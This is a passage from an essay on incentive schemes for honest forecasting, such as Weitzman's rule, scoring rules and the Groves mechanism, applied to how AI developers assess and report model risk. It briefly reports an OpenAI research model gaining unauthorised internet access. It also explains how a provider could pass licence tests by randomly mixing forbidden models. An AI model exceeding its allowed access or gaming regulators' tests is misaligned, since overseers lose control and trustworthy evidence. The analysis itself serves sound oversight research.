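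Karnofsky had a reason to stress the pressure, because it supported a change he had been seeking for about a year. But the pressure is awkward for an insider to admit, and the incentives would lead one to expect it. His assurance about the decisions themselves is weaker evidence, because people may be less frank about their own unit than about others, as Prendergast suspected of his Irish managers. Outsiders would need to see the closest decisions and the arguments on each side to judge whether Anthropic's staff resisted the pressure as well as he believes.

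Anthropic did make one finding against its own interest under the old policy. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people build weapons was low. This counts in the company's favour, though it was able to put the safeguards in place and the finding did not stop development. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the stage when a developer can no longer make a good case that risk is low, but can't yet make a convincing case that it is high, the "grey zone". He expects it to last a long time.

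When the evidence is uncertain, pressure can bias an assessment. Suppose a safety team thinks a model is 60% likely to have crossed a threshold. If saying that the model had crossed it would halt the company for a year, every ambiguous test result becomes a reason to wait for more evidence, and the assessment can come out too low without anyone lying. If the company would only have to write an uncomfortable paragraph, the team can report 60%.

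### What version 3 pulls apart

Karnofsky's diagnosis resembles Masschelein's list of the purposes that one budget figure serves. In the old policy, pairing thresholds with safeguards served as a recommendation to the whole industry, a framework for assessing risk and a way to make Anthropic's staff build safeguards quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides these purposes among three documents or parts of documents.

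| Part | What it contains | If the news is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide recommendations | Safeguards that every developer should have at each threshold | Anthropic argues for wider action but does not commit to acting alone |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic's own goals for security and other safeguards | Anthropic reports publicly that it missed a goal |
| Risk reports | Anthropic's assessment of current risk, every three to six months | Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead |

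Karnofsky expects the risk reports to be more honest because Anthropic no longer imposes excessive penalties on itself for reaching certain conclusions. The company now has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, rather than argue that it has met a standard.

For example, when a model crosses the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's own plan under version 3.0 is to extend its existing protections to more uses and send policymakers recommendations on early detection. Stopping well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing the model is now a recommendation for the industry. Admitting that a model has crossed the threshold would now mean some extra work for Anthropic, where before it could have meant a halt.

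Some penalties remain. Anthropic will still delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors near that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve any risk report that relies on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

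A finding that a model is "highly capable" therefore still has consequences, including outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model can meet that definition if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and AI's own work is plausibly behind much of the increase. For October, METR estimates progress at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI. That would put Anthropic close to the threshold if the two organizations use similar baselines. Anthropic also writes the definition, and has revised it twice since February.

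Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time, which puts less pressure on the assessment than a fixed rule would but also gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

### More honest and less useful

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, even if it reports those risks honestly. They point out that a pause would have been a credible signal because it would have cost the company so much. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release will not draw the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which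 they compare to grading its own homework.

They ended up more favourable. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and argue that a company does better to be open about its limits than to retain a promise it won't follow. If Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models. Karnofsky goes further and doubts that any leading developer would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. He also thinks that a developer pausing alone in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

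This defence answers the complaint that Anthropic gave up a real safeguard, since a promise that nobody would keep protects no one. It does less to show that the reports will be useful. In Jensen's scheme, the division head's forecast stays useful after headquarters stops paying for it, because headquarters still uses it to decide to buy steel for 100 pumps. Anthropic, by contrast, both writes the risk report and decides what to do about it. Regulators could act on the report instead, but the prospect of their intervening would again attach a penalty to it. Version 3 removes only the penalties Anthropic had set for itself, so the company still has an interest in how investors, customers and governments read the report.

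The new arrangement may also have moved the temptation to the roadmap, where staff can gain by setting easy goals. Karnofsky argues that goals will still drive people because missing one will embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. When Anthropic drafted the roadmap, it asked the people responsible for each goal whether they thought it was achievable. This is participative budgeting with pay tied to the targets, so Jensen would expect the goals to be easy. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because the company can't reach it, but that does not help if the goal was low from the start. An outsider can partly check for this by comparing the goals with those of other developers, as Karnofsky suggests for roadmaps in general.

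### Permission to proceed

OpenAI still makes a model's progress toward release depend on its safety assessment, a link that Anthropic has loosened. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's system of safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

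A decision now depends on the finding, which answers the critics of version 3. But the people who write a safety case need a favourable finding to get approval, just as the bridge promoter needs a favourable estimate. OpenAI should expect some of the pressure Karnofsky described, though less if a failed review delays one model by a few weeks than if it stops the company for years.

A company can reduce that pressure without giving up the review. Jensen's argument applies to the forecaster's reward, and the firm can still base its decisions on the forecast. OpenAI could use a safety case to decide whether to release a model, while keeping the pay and promotion of its authors and reviewers independent of its conclusion. Staff who own shares would still have some stake, because they would gain from a timely release.

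Attaching the consequence to an event instead of an opinion also helps. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It is much easier to establish whether a model reached the internet than whether it has crossed a capability threshold, so the staff who assess it have less room to bias the answer. But such a rule takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and outsiders still depend on the company to tell them.

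## Pay for accurate forecasts

Under Jensen's flat pay, the head of the pump division has no reason to spend a week calling customers to find out whether the right figure is 100 or 120. Headquarters can provide that reason by paying for accuracy. Economists call a pay rule truth-inducing when forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting what they really expect.

### Letting the manager pick the target

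The Soviet government introduced a rule of this kind for its state enterprises in 1971, and *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) explains why it should produce honest targets. If headquarters used the rule for the pump division, it would first set a tentative target and a tentative bonus for meeting it. The division head could then raise or lower the target, and the planned bonus would rise or fall with it by a fixed amount, β (beta), per pump. At the end of the year, headquarters would add a smaller amount, α (alpha), for every pump sold above the chosen target, or subtract a larger amount, γ (gamma), for every pump short of it.

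planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (chosen target − tentative target)

final bonus = planned bonus + α × (sales − chosen target), if sales reach the target

final bonus = planned bonus − γ × (chosen target − sales), if they fall short

In this example, a division has a tentative target of 80 pumps and a tentative bonus of 50, in hundreds of dollars. The parameters are α = 0.6, β = 1 and γ = 1.6. The division head knows that the division will sell 100 pumps.

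| Chosen target | Planned bonus | Adjustment at year end | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | +12 | 62 |
| 90 | 60 | +6 | 66 |
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 110 | 80 | −16 | 64 |
| 120 | 90 | −32 | 58 |

The honest target pays best because α is below β and β is below γ. A pump that the division head promises in advance earns 1, but an unpromised pump earns only 0.6, so leaving it out of the target loses 0.4. A pump that they promise and don't sell earns 1 and then costs 1.6, a net loss of 0.6. If α were higher than β, the division head would do best with a target of zero. If γ were lower than β, they would profit from promising pumps they couldn't sell. Official Soviet guidance put γ at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it.

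A real division head doesn't know that sales will be 100. They can ask whether to add one more pump to the target. If sales reach the higher target, that pump earns 0.4 more than it would have earned as a surprise, and if sales fall short, it costs 0.6. Adding pumps pays until the chance of meeting the target, p, has fallen so far that the two sides balance:

p × (β − α) = (1 − p) × (γ − β)

p = (γ − β) / (γ − α) = 0.6 / 1.0 = 60%

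The division head does best by choosing the target they have a 60% chance of meeting. If they think sales will be around 100, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 10, that target is 97 or 98. Headquarters can change the rates to get a different figure. If it lowered γ to 1.4, the division head would do best with a target they had a 50% chance of meeting, and if it raised γ to 4.6, with one they had a 90% chance of meeting. When a division negotiates a budget of 85 in the ordinary way, headquarters can't tell how likely the division is to meet it, because it doesn't know how much slack the budget contains.

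Weitzman advises setting β in proportion to the value of a promised pump, α to the value of an unexpected one and γ to the damage when a promised pump fails to appear. The division head then earns more for pumps that the factory knew about in time, which deals with the coordination problem that flat pay leaves open. He also suggests the rule for construction contracts. A firm building a pilot nuclear reactor knows the likely cost better than the government does. If it bears part of any overrun and keeps a smaller part of any saving, it has reason to estimate too high. Under the three-rate rule, it would earn more for a lower estimate and lose more for exceeding it.

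### Scoring a probability

Many important forecasts are about whether something will happen at all. For these, economists and statisticians use proper scoring rules, formulas that score a stated probability against the outcome so that the best expected score comes from stating one's real belief. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an investor who pays an analyst to say how likely a project is to succeed. The payment is

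100 × [1 − (r − x)²]

where r is the probability the analyst reports, and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the quadratic scoring rule. If the analyst believes that the chance of success is 75%, the possible reports pay as follows.

| Reported chance | Payment after success | Payment after failure | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 75% | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 |
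| 90% | 99 | 19 | 79 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 75 |

An analyst who believes p and reports r loses 100 × (r − p)² on average. The loss is zero only when the report equals the belief, whatever that belief is. Because the difference is squared, a small lie loses very little. An analyst who believes 75% and reports 80% loses a quarter of a unit out of a possible 100, so even a slight outside interest in the answer can outweigh the score.

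A proper rule may also pay too little for the analyst to do the research. Liu and Saona look for the rule that gives the analyst the strongest reason to do research when the investor can pay only up to a fixed maximum. For a yes-or-no event, they show that one such rule bases the payment only on the outcome and on whether the report is above or below the probability both sides started with. This rewards the analyst for finding out whether the project is more or less promising than it seemed. However, the analyst gains nothing by reporting 80% rather than 90%, so an investor who needs the exact figure may prefer the quadratic rule.

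### Two divisions and one supply of steel

Weitzman's rule, which pays a manager for their own division's results, fails when the forecast also decides how much of a shared resource the division gets. Suppose headquarters has 10 tonnes of steel to divide between the northern and southern divisions. With x tonnes, the northern division makes a profit of 20x − ½x², in thousands of dollars, and the southern division makes 16x − ½x². Everyone knows the form of these expressions, but only the division heads know the 20 and the 16. Headquarters asks for those two numbers and divides the steel to maximize total reported profit. If both heads report honestly, the north gets 7 tonnes and the south gets 3.

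| The north reports | Steel (north, south) | North's profit | South's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the truth | 7, 3 | 115.5 | 43.5 | 159 |
| 24 | 9, 1 | 139.5 | 15.5 | 155 |

If the head of the northern division is paid based on that division's own profit, they will report 24. The division gains 24 from the lie, but the firm as a whole loses 4.

The Groves mechanism removes that gain. Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb adapted it to company budgets in 1979, and *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) describes a version for two divisions. Each head earns a share of their own division's actual profit plus the other division's reported profit. The northern head now earns a share of 159 after telling the truth and of 155 after lying. They can't change what the south reports, so they earn the most by helping headquarters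 put the steel where it earns most. Each head therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other one does.

Sharing the firm's actual profit among the division heads is simpler but gives a weaker guarantee. The allocation depends only on the difference between the two reports, so if the southern head adds 4 to the true figure, the northern head should add 4 as well, or the steel will go to the wrong place.

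The Groves mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion between the two heads. If both add 4 to their forecasts, headquarters still splits the steel 7 and 3, but the northern head's pay now depends on 171 instead of 159, and the southern head's on 187. Headquarters pays more and gets nothing in return. In theory the pact should collapse, because each head earns even more by telling the truth while the other exaggerates. The northern head would then earn a share of 175 instead of 171.

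### The schemes in the laboratory

Accounting researchers have tested truth-inducing pay since the 1980s, mostly by giving volunteers a simple task and letting them propose their own output targets, called budgets. They usually compare it with slack-inducing pay, which rewards low budgets. *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) used a slack-inducing scheme with students who turned numbers into letters with a code key. The students earned $1.35 a round plus five cents for every unit above their own budget. A student who expected to finish 20 units, and did, would earn $1.35 with an honest budget and $2.35 with a budget of zero.

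*Participative Budgeting* (Chow, Cooper and Waller, 1988) compared the two kinds of pay. When only the subordinate knew what the subordinate could do, slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme, but it was about the same under both schemes when the superior also knew. A board or regulator would want to use the scheme in the first situation, when it doesn't know what the forecaster knows.

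Other results were less encouraging. In a 1988 experiment by William Waller, which Stevens summarizes, switching people from slack-inducing to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only among those who were indifferent to risk. Mark Young had found in 1985 that dislike of risk was an important cause of slack. Weitzman's formula helps explain why risk matters. With a low target, one pump more or less changes the bonus by 0.6, but with a high target the change can be 1.6. A cautious manager accepts a slightly lower average bonus in return for a steadier one. Weitzman calculated that such a manager would choose a target with a better chance of success than the 60% the rates imply. Headquarters can't tell how much better unless it knows how cautious the manager is.

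In 1991, Chow, Cooper and Haddad tested a cruder method, which barred people from setting a budget below a limit based on their own past performance. It reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay. But the limit is a form of ratchet. Good performance one year raises it the next, which gives people a reason to hold back. Stevens notes that the early experiments lasted only one to three rounds. That is probably too short for people to learn to do this.

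The schemes also had less slack to remove than theory predicts. Waller's participants under slack-inducing pay set their budgets at 80% of expected performance on average, though a budget of zero would have paid best. Truth-inducing pay might even weaken this restraint. Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, asked people after a budgeting experiment whether significant slack was unethical. Those on slack-inducing pay tended to say yes, and those on truth-inducing pay did not. The difference may only reflect guilt, since the first group had built up more slack. But a firm that replaces a duty to report honestly with a payment for doing so may lead its staff to treat honesty as a matter of money.

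A cautious analyst who believes the probability is 75% may prefer a certain 75 to a gamble between 93.75 and 43.75, and so report 50%. When the forecast is a probability, the investor can address this by turning the score into lottery tickets, so that a score of 81.25 gives an 81.25% chance of winning a fixed prize. Only the chance of winning now varies, and even a cautious person wants the highest chance. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a leading rule of this kind and found that it failed two weak conditions for getting honest answers from real people. Their 2020 working paper reports that when participants were told the probability and given a clear explanation of the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false. Only 15% of people consistently told the truth. The false reports leaned toward the middle, apparently because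 people misjudged how the rule paid.

Arnold and colleagues tested the Groves mechanism by having pairs of participants run two divisions for ten rounds. Some pairs could exchange anonymous messages before reporting but could not make binding agreements. Without messages, people misreported significantly, either because they misunderstood the mechanism or because they cared about the other player's pay. With messages, they colluded, and the average misreport more than tripled. Their agreements lasted through the final round, although in theory they should have collapsed at once. When every round carried a chance of an audit, misreporting fell almost to the level seen without messages, but participants kept colluding.

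Reports were closer to the truth under plain profit sharing than under any version of the Groves mechanism, and headquarters earned more whether or not the two division heads could exchange messages. Messages helped because the heads could match their reports, which they did in 75% of cases with messages and 30% without. The version with messages is probably the better guide to real companies, where division heads talk to each other. Earlier experiments had favoured the Groves mechanism, but mostly compared it with schemes that, in theory, give no reason for honesty when divisions compete for a resource. Arnold and colleagues report that no firm seems to pay its managers using the Groves mechanism.

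### Effort, and what the Soviet planners did next

Weitzman's basic calculation treats sales as a matter of luck. In practice a division head can sell more by working harder, and how hard they work depends on the target. Suppose closing one more sale takes effort they value at 1. Below the target, the sale saves them 1.6, so they make it. Above the target, it earns them only 0.6, so they don't. Sales therefore tend to land on the target. This helps the factory, which can rely on the figure, but it means that a close match between target and result is not evidence of good forecasting. The proof that honest reporting is each manager's best strategy under the Groves mechanism also assumes that managers don't mind effort, as Cohen and Loeb (1984) point out in *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*.

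The ratchet is a more serious problem. The division head who honestly chooses a target of 100 and sells 100 pumps earns 70. If headquarters then raises next year's tentative target from 80 to 100 and leaves the tentative bonus at 50, the same performance earns 50. Headquarters has to keep its starting figures fixed long enough that the division head doesn't expect an honest target this year to reduce later bonuses. The Soviet rules fixed the figures for each year at the start of a five-year plan, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extended the analysis to planners who adjust later targets to past results.

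Weitzman wrote too early to judge how the reform worked. The rule was mandatory for every enterprise, but he had read that some struggled to understand or apply it, and that some planners were unsure how strictly to enforce it when circumstances changed. Soviet authorities had altered earlier bonus schemes to even out payments between enterprises. If they did so again, the managers who had earned the most from accurate, ambitious targets would lose the most.

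*The Socialist Economic System*, a set of university lecture slides, states more bluntly that the scheme failed because planners raised the next period's target. According to the slides, Soviet planners had copied it from incentive schemes at IBM, where it worked. The slides argue that it worked there because American managers can leave for another employer, so a company that punishes good results loses its managers, whereas Soviet managers had only the state to work for. The argument is plausible, but the slides cite no source for the IBM story.

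### When the forecaster also reports the result

All these rules need a result that both sides trust. Headquarters can count pumps, but some results reach the recipient only through the forecaster. *Honest Lies* (Hao and Houser, 2011) tested such a case. Participants stated how likely each side of a fair four-sided die was to come up, and a quadratic scoring rule set their pay. Giving each side 25% paid $15.63 whatever happened. Putting 100% on one side paid $25 if it came up and nothing otherwise. The experimenter checked the roll in one group, while people in the other knew from the start that they would roll in private and report the first result themselves.

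A purely selfish person in the second group would put 100% on, say, the three, then report a three and collect $25. Instead, about 95% of the group gave predictions that looked honest, with no side above 50%, and that were statistically indistinguishable from those of the group whose rolls the experimenter checked. Many of them then lied about the roll. Among those who had rated some side as likelier than the others, 71% reported the result that paid them best, though only about 30% would be expected to have rolled it. Hao and Houser estimate that 44% were telling the truth. The liars gave up about $6 each, a quarter of the maximum, by not putting 100% on one side.

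Hao and Houser take some comfort from this, because the predictions stayed reasonable even though people could cheat on the result. But the recipient of a forecast should worry about the cheating. A person who gives a sensible probability and then reports a convenient outcome will score well, and the recipient will learn nothing from the score. If an AI developer forecasts how its next model will do on a dangerous-capability test and then runs the test itself, a close match between forecast and result is weak evidence that it forecasts well.

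### Scoring an AI developer

At an AI company, these rules could work for forecasts that can soon be checked. Researchers could state the probability that a model now in training will solve a given set of hacking tasks, or that a security team will finish its work by June. A manager could score dozens of these forecasts a year, with someone other than the forecaster running the tests. The bonus need not be large, since a single researcher often gains little from any one answer, though researchers who own shares in the company or whose project depends on the result gain more.

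Scoring the company as a whole is much harder for a regulator, partly because the company affects the outcome by deciding when to train a model, which abilities to work on and how thoroughly to test for them. If it forecasts a 95% chance that none of its models will cross a capability threshold this year, it can help the forecast come true by postponing a test until January. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster can't affect the outcome, an assumption that a 1956 paper by McCarthy made explicit. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that, in a model where the forecast itself shifts the probability of the event, no strictly proper rule makes the honest report the best one, except in special cases such as an even chance. Adding a penalty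 for discovered misreports does not fix this.

The company also gains or loses from what others do with the forecast. Boutilier (2011) shows in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* how to correct for this by adding a payment that cancels the expert's interest in the decision. If a gloomy forecast would cost the expert $10,000 by stopping a project, the payment makes up the $10,000. The method assumes that the payment's designer knows the expert's stake exactly. A board might be able to estimate what a cancelled project costs a division head, but a regulator has little idea what a three-month delay costs an AI developer, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate the cost.

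*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a forecaster who is scored for accuracy but also wants the forecast to win approval. It shows that the recipient can still approve the right cases by requiring a higher forecast than it needs. The recipient sets the requirement so that a forecaster whose honest forecast only just meets the real need would lose as much in score by exaggerating to reach it as they would gain from approval.

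Suppose a regulator wants to approve a model only if the developer is at least 90% sure that its safeguards will hold for a year. Approval is worth $100 million to the developer, and the regulator pays for the forecast by the quadratic rule, with a maximum of $40 billion. A developer that is 90% sure but reports 95% loses 0.05² × $40 billion, or $100 million, in expected payment. The regulator can therefore approve every report of 95% or more. Developers that are less than 90% sure would lose more by reporting 95% than they would gain from approval, so they don't apply. Those between 90% and 95% sure report 95% and get approved, as the regulator wants.

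The maximum payment is absurdly large, though, and it can't be made much smaller. The most a developer that is 90% sure can exaggerate is to report 100%, which costs it an average of 1% of the maximum payment. For this lie to cost $100 million, the maximum must be at least $10 billion. Fines would create the same incentives, but they would have to be just as large.

Catastrophes are the hardest case because they are rare and a low probability is easy to understate. If a developer believes that its models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year but reports 0.1%, a quadratic rule with a maximum payment of $1 million reduces its expected payment by only $81. Other scoring rules penalize this kind of error more heavily, but they also need outcomes to score. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the true risk is 1% a year, and 99% if it is 0.1%. A decade without a disaster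 is therefore weak evidence of whether the developer reported honestly, and after a disaster the payment may not matter.

### Selling a licence that a bad model can't pay off

Instead of asking for a forecast, a regulator could make the developer bet on its own model. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which every provider of an AI model pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence caps the provider's earnings based on how its model does on the regulator's tests. The regulator offers only licences under which a provider that breaks the rules can't expect to earn back the fee.

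One of their experiments used a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250. The simplest licence with those figures lets a provider earn 250 if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If models that break the rules pass no more than 6% of the time, their providers can expect at most 0.06 × 250 = 15, the same as the fee. A provider whose model passes 80% of the time can expect 200, or 185 after the fee. Providers know their own models better than the regulator does, so those whose models break the rules have no reason to enter. The regulator can then learn what it needs from who pays the fee, without relying on what providers write.

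In the experiment, models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared in front of water, so an ordinary model could do well by looking at the background, which the regulator had forbidden. As test pictures accumulated, the licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut rose in value to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee of 15. The regulator already knew what a forbidden model's answers looked like, which it often would not with a new kind of danger.

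Singh and colleagues also prove that such a scheme can separate good providers from bad ones only if every random mixture of forbidden models is itself forbidden. (The set of forbidden test results must also include its own boundary, a technical condition.) Many ordinary rules fail the mixture condition. Suppose a model must score at least 60 on each of two tests, and a provider has two forbidden models, one scoring 100 and 40 and the other 40 and 100. If the provider sends each question to one of them at random, it scores about 70 on both tests and passes without improving either model. The regulator could tighten its licences until the mixture loses money, but licences pay according to test results, so an honest provider whose single model produces the same results would lose money too. A checklist on which a model must pass every item generally has this flaw. Regulators can avoid it with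 a stricter rule that excludes some good models, or with a weighted average of the scores, which lets a strong result make up for a weak one.

The guarantee also assumes that providers care about the money they can expect to earn under the licence. That may be true of a firm selling credit-scoring software, but a leading AI developer might accept a loss on the licence to keep its investors or keep up with a rival. The developer would also owe no entry fee while it used a model only in its own research.

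## Word the question so that the answer can be checked

A pay rule that rewards accuracy has to compare a forecast with a result, so it fails when nobody can say which results would prove the forecast wrong. If headquarters asks the head of the pump division how next year is looking and the answer is "fairly good", the division head can defend that answer whether the division sells 85 pumps or 110.

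### From "fairly good" to a number

Headquarters would do better to ask how many pumps the division will deliver between 1 January and 31 December. It should decide in advance how to count unclear cases, such as pumps that customers order in December and receive in January. Otherwise the division head can wait for the results and pick the definition that looks best. The wording is good enough if two people who disagree about the forecast would agree, a year later, on who was right.

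Headquarters can't judge from a single figure of 100 how sure the division head is, so it can also ask for a low figure that sales have a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that they have a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If the division head expects about 100, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 10, those figures are about 87 and 113. The factory can use them to decide how much spare steel to hold. Over many such forecasts, about eight results in ten should fall between the two figures, so headquarters can check the forecaster.

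A forecaster who is asked whether something will happen can give a percentage rather than a word such as "likely", which means different things to different people, even among professionals. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, and his colleagues agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, according to his *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

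If respondents choose from a list, the options have to be fine enough for the decision. A board that asks whether a serious fire at the factory is "likely" or "unlikely" will hear "unlikely" both from a safety manager who puts the chance at 0.1% and from one who puts it at 40%. If the board would install sprinklers if the chance were 1% or more, it needs separate options for chances above and below 1%.

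The wording should not suggest which answer headquarters wants. "Please confirm that the June opening is still achievable" encourages people to say yes, so it is better to ask "What is the chance that the plant opens by 30 June?" It also helps to leave hopeful titles off the form.

People should also write down their first answer in private. Once the division head has said 85 in a meeting, a sales manager who expected 100 has to contradict their boss to say so. Discussion is still useful because somebody may know about a lost customer. Headquarters can collect the private answers, let people talk and revise, and keep both sets. If every revision moves towards the boss's number, headquarters should ask why.

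### Honest people miss too

A well-worded question makes errors visible, but it doesn't prevent them. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied a survey in which American finance chiefs gave ranges like the one above for the stock market's return over the next year. They gave more than 13,300 ranges over ten years. The actual return should have fallen inside about 80% of them, but it fell inside only 36%.

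A finance chief gains little by misleading academics about the stock market, so this is probably honest overconfidence. The overconfidence is also large. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the forecasts, the ranges would have had to be nearly three times as wide to contain 80% of the results. The evidence is weaker than the total of 13,300 forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and the period included the 2008 crash. But finance chiefs who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own firms' prospects, which are closer to what a board needs to know.

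People can misjudge their own work even after they have finished it. In a 2025 trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

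The sample was small, and the margin of error on the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. AI tools have also improved greatly since. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

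The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date, but the trial still gives reason to be cautious about surveys. The programmers had just done the work and had no evident reason to lie, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. When staff at an AI developer say that a model has doubled their output, readers have good reason to doubt the number, but they can't correct it by subtracting the gap METR found, which came from different people using older tools.

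### Sixteen people and a threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied on a staff survey to decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model reaches this threshold when it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely.

Anthropic had built automated tests to help rule out that a model had reached the threshold, but its *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of them to do so. One test asks the model to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental set of supporting tools. On a separate group of research tasks, it scored 0.61, while Anthropic would have been confident that the model fell short of the threshold only if it had scored below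 0.60. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, and based it mainly on the opinions of 16 technical staff.

Anthropic asked 16 people whether the model, given three months of improvements to the tools around it, had a better than even chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that they either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the system card, Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

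Some of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic therefore had a reason to go back to them, and it published the original split of 11, 3 and 2 alongside the final count. It also had less at stake than usual, because it had already promised to write the risk report that crossing the threshold would require. But the survey had several faults that would have weakened its result even if everyone involved had wanted the truth.

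The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. The table shows three imaginary groups of 16 and how the survey would count them.

| What the 16 people believe | Count who say "likely" | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| All think 2% | 0 of 16 | 2% |
| All think 45% | 0 of 16 | 45% |
| Eleven think 2%, five think 60% | 5 of 16 | 20% |

The first two groups look identical, though one considers the capability remote and the other thinks it almost as likely as not. The third group looks the most worried, but its average estimate is less than half the second group's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". A survey can't support a rating like that if its results would be the same whether respondents put the probability of the capability at 2% or 45%.

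The follow-up was also lopsided. Suppose 20 people answer a confusing question. Eight believe the answer is yes and 12 believe it is no, but a quarter of each group ticks the wrong box. Nine people will then say yes, including 3 by mistake, and 11 will say no, including 2 by mistake. If the company rechecks only the yes answers, it will find the 3 mistakes and report 6 instead of the true figure of 8. Rechecking everyone would find all 5 mistakes.

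The confusion came partly from the wording. Staff had to imagine better tools, decide what counted as a replacement and then judge whether the chance exceeded 50%. The explanations Anthropic received suggest that some staff were thinking of a different event from the one it meant.

METR reviewed the part of the risk report that dealt with automated research and published its judgement in May 2026. It considered the survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and the title and table headings pointed towards ruling the capability out. One person had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's complaint was about the method, and it had no reason to expect that the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on staff.

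The sample matters even if every answer is sound. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. Anthropic's sample was not random. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of its models, and this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. It had a fair reason, since heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. But light users may not know what a model can do, and the change made the answers more modest. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, lower than in the earlier surveys. Publishing the answers of heavy and light users separately would have shown how much the choice of sample affected the results.

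METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. By May it had its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A recipient should judge the conclusion and the evidence separately, because a developer whose weak evidence happens to support a correct conclusion may use the same kind of evidence for the next model, when the conclusion could be wrong.

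### The question rewritten

METR recommended a larger sample, finer answers and different framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. A survey that followed this advice could have a plain title, such as "Claude Opus 4.6 and research work", and ask two questions like these:

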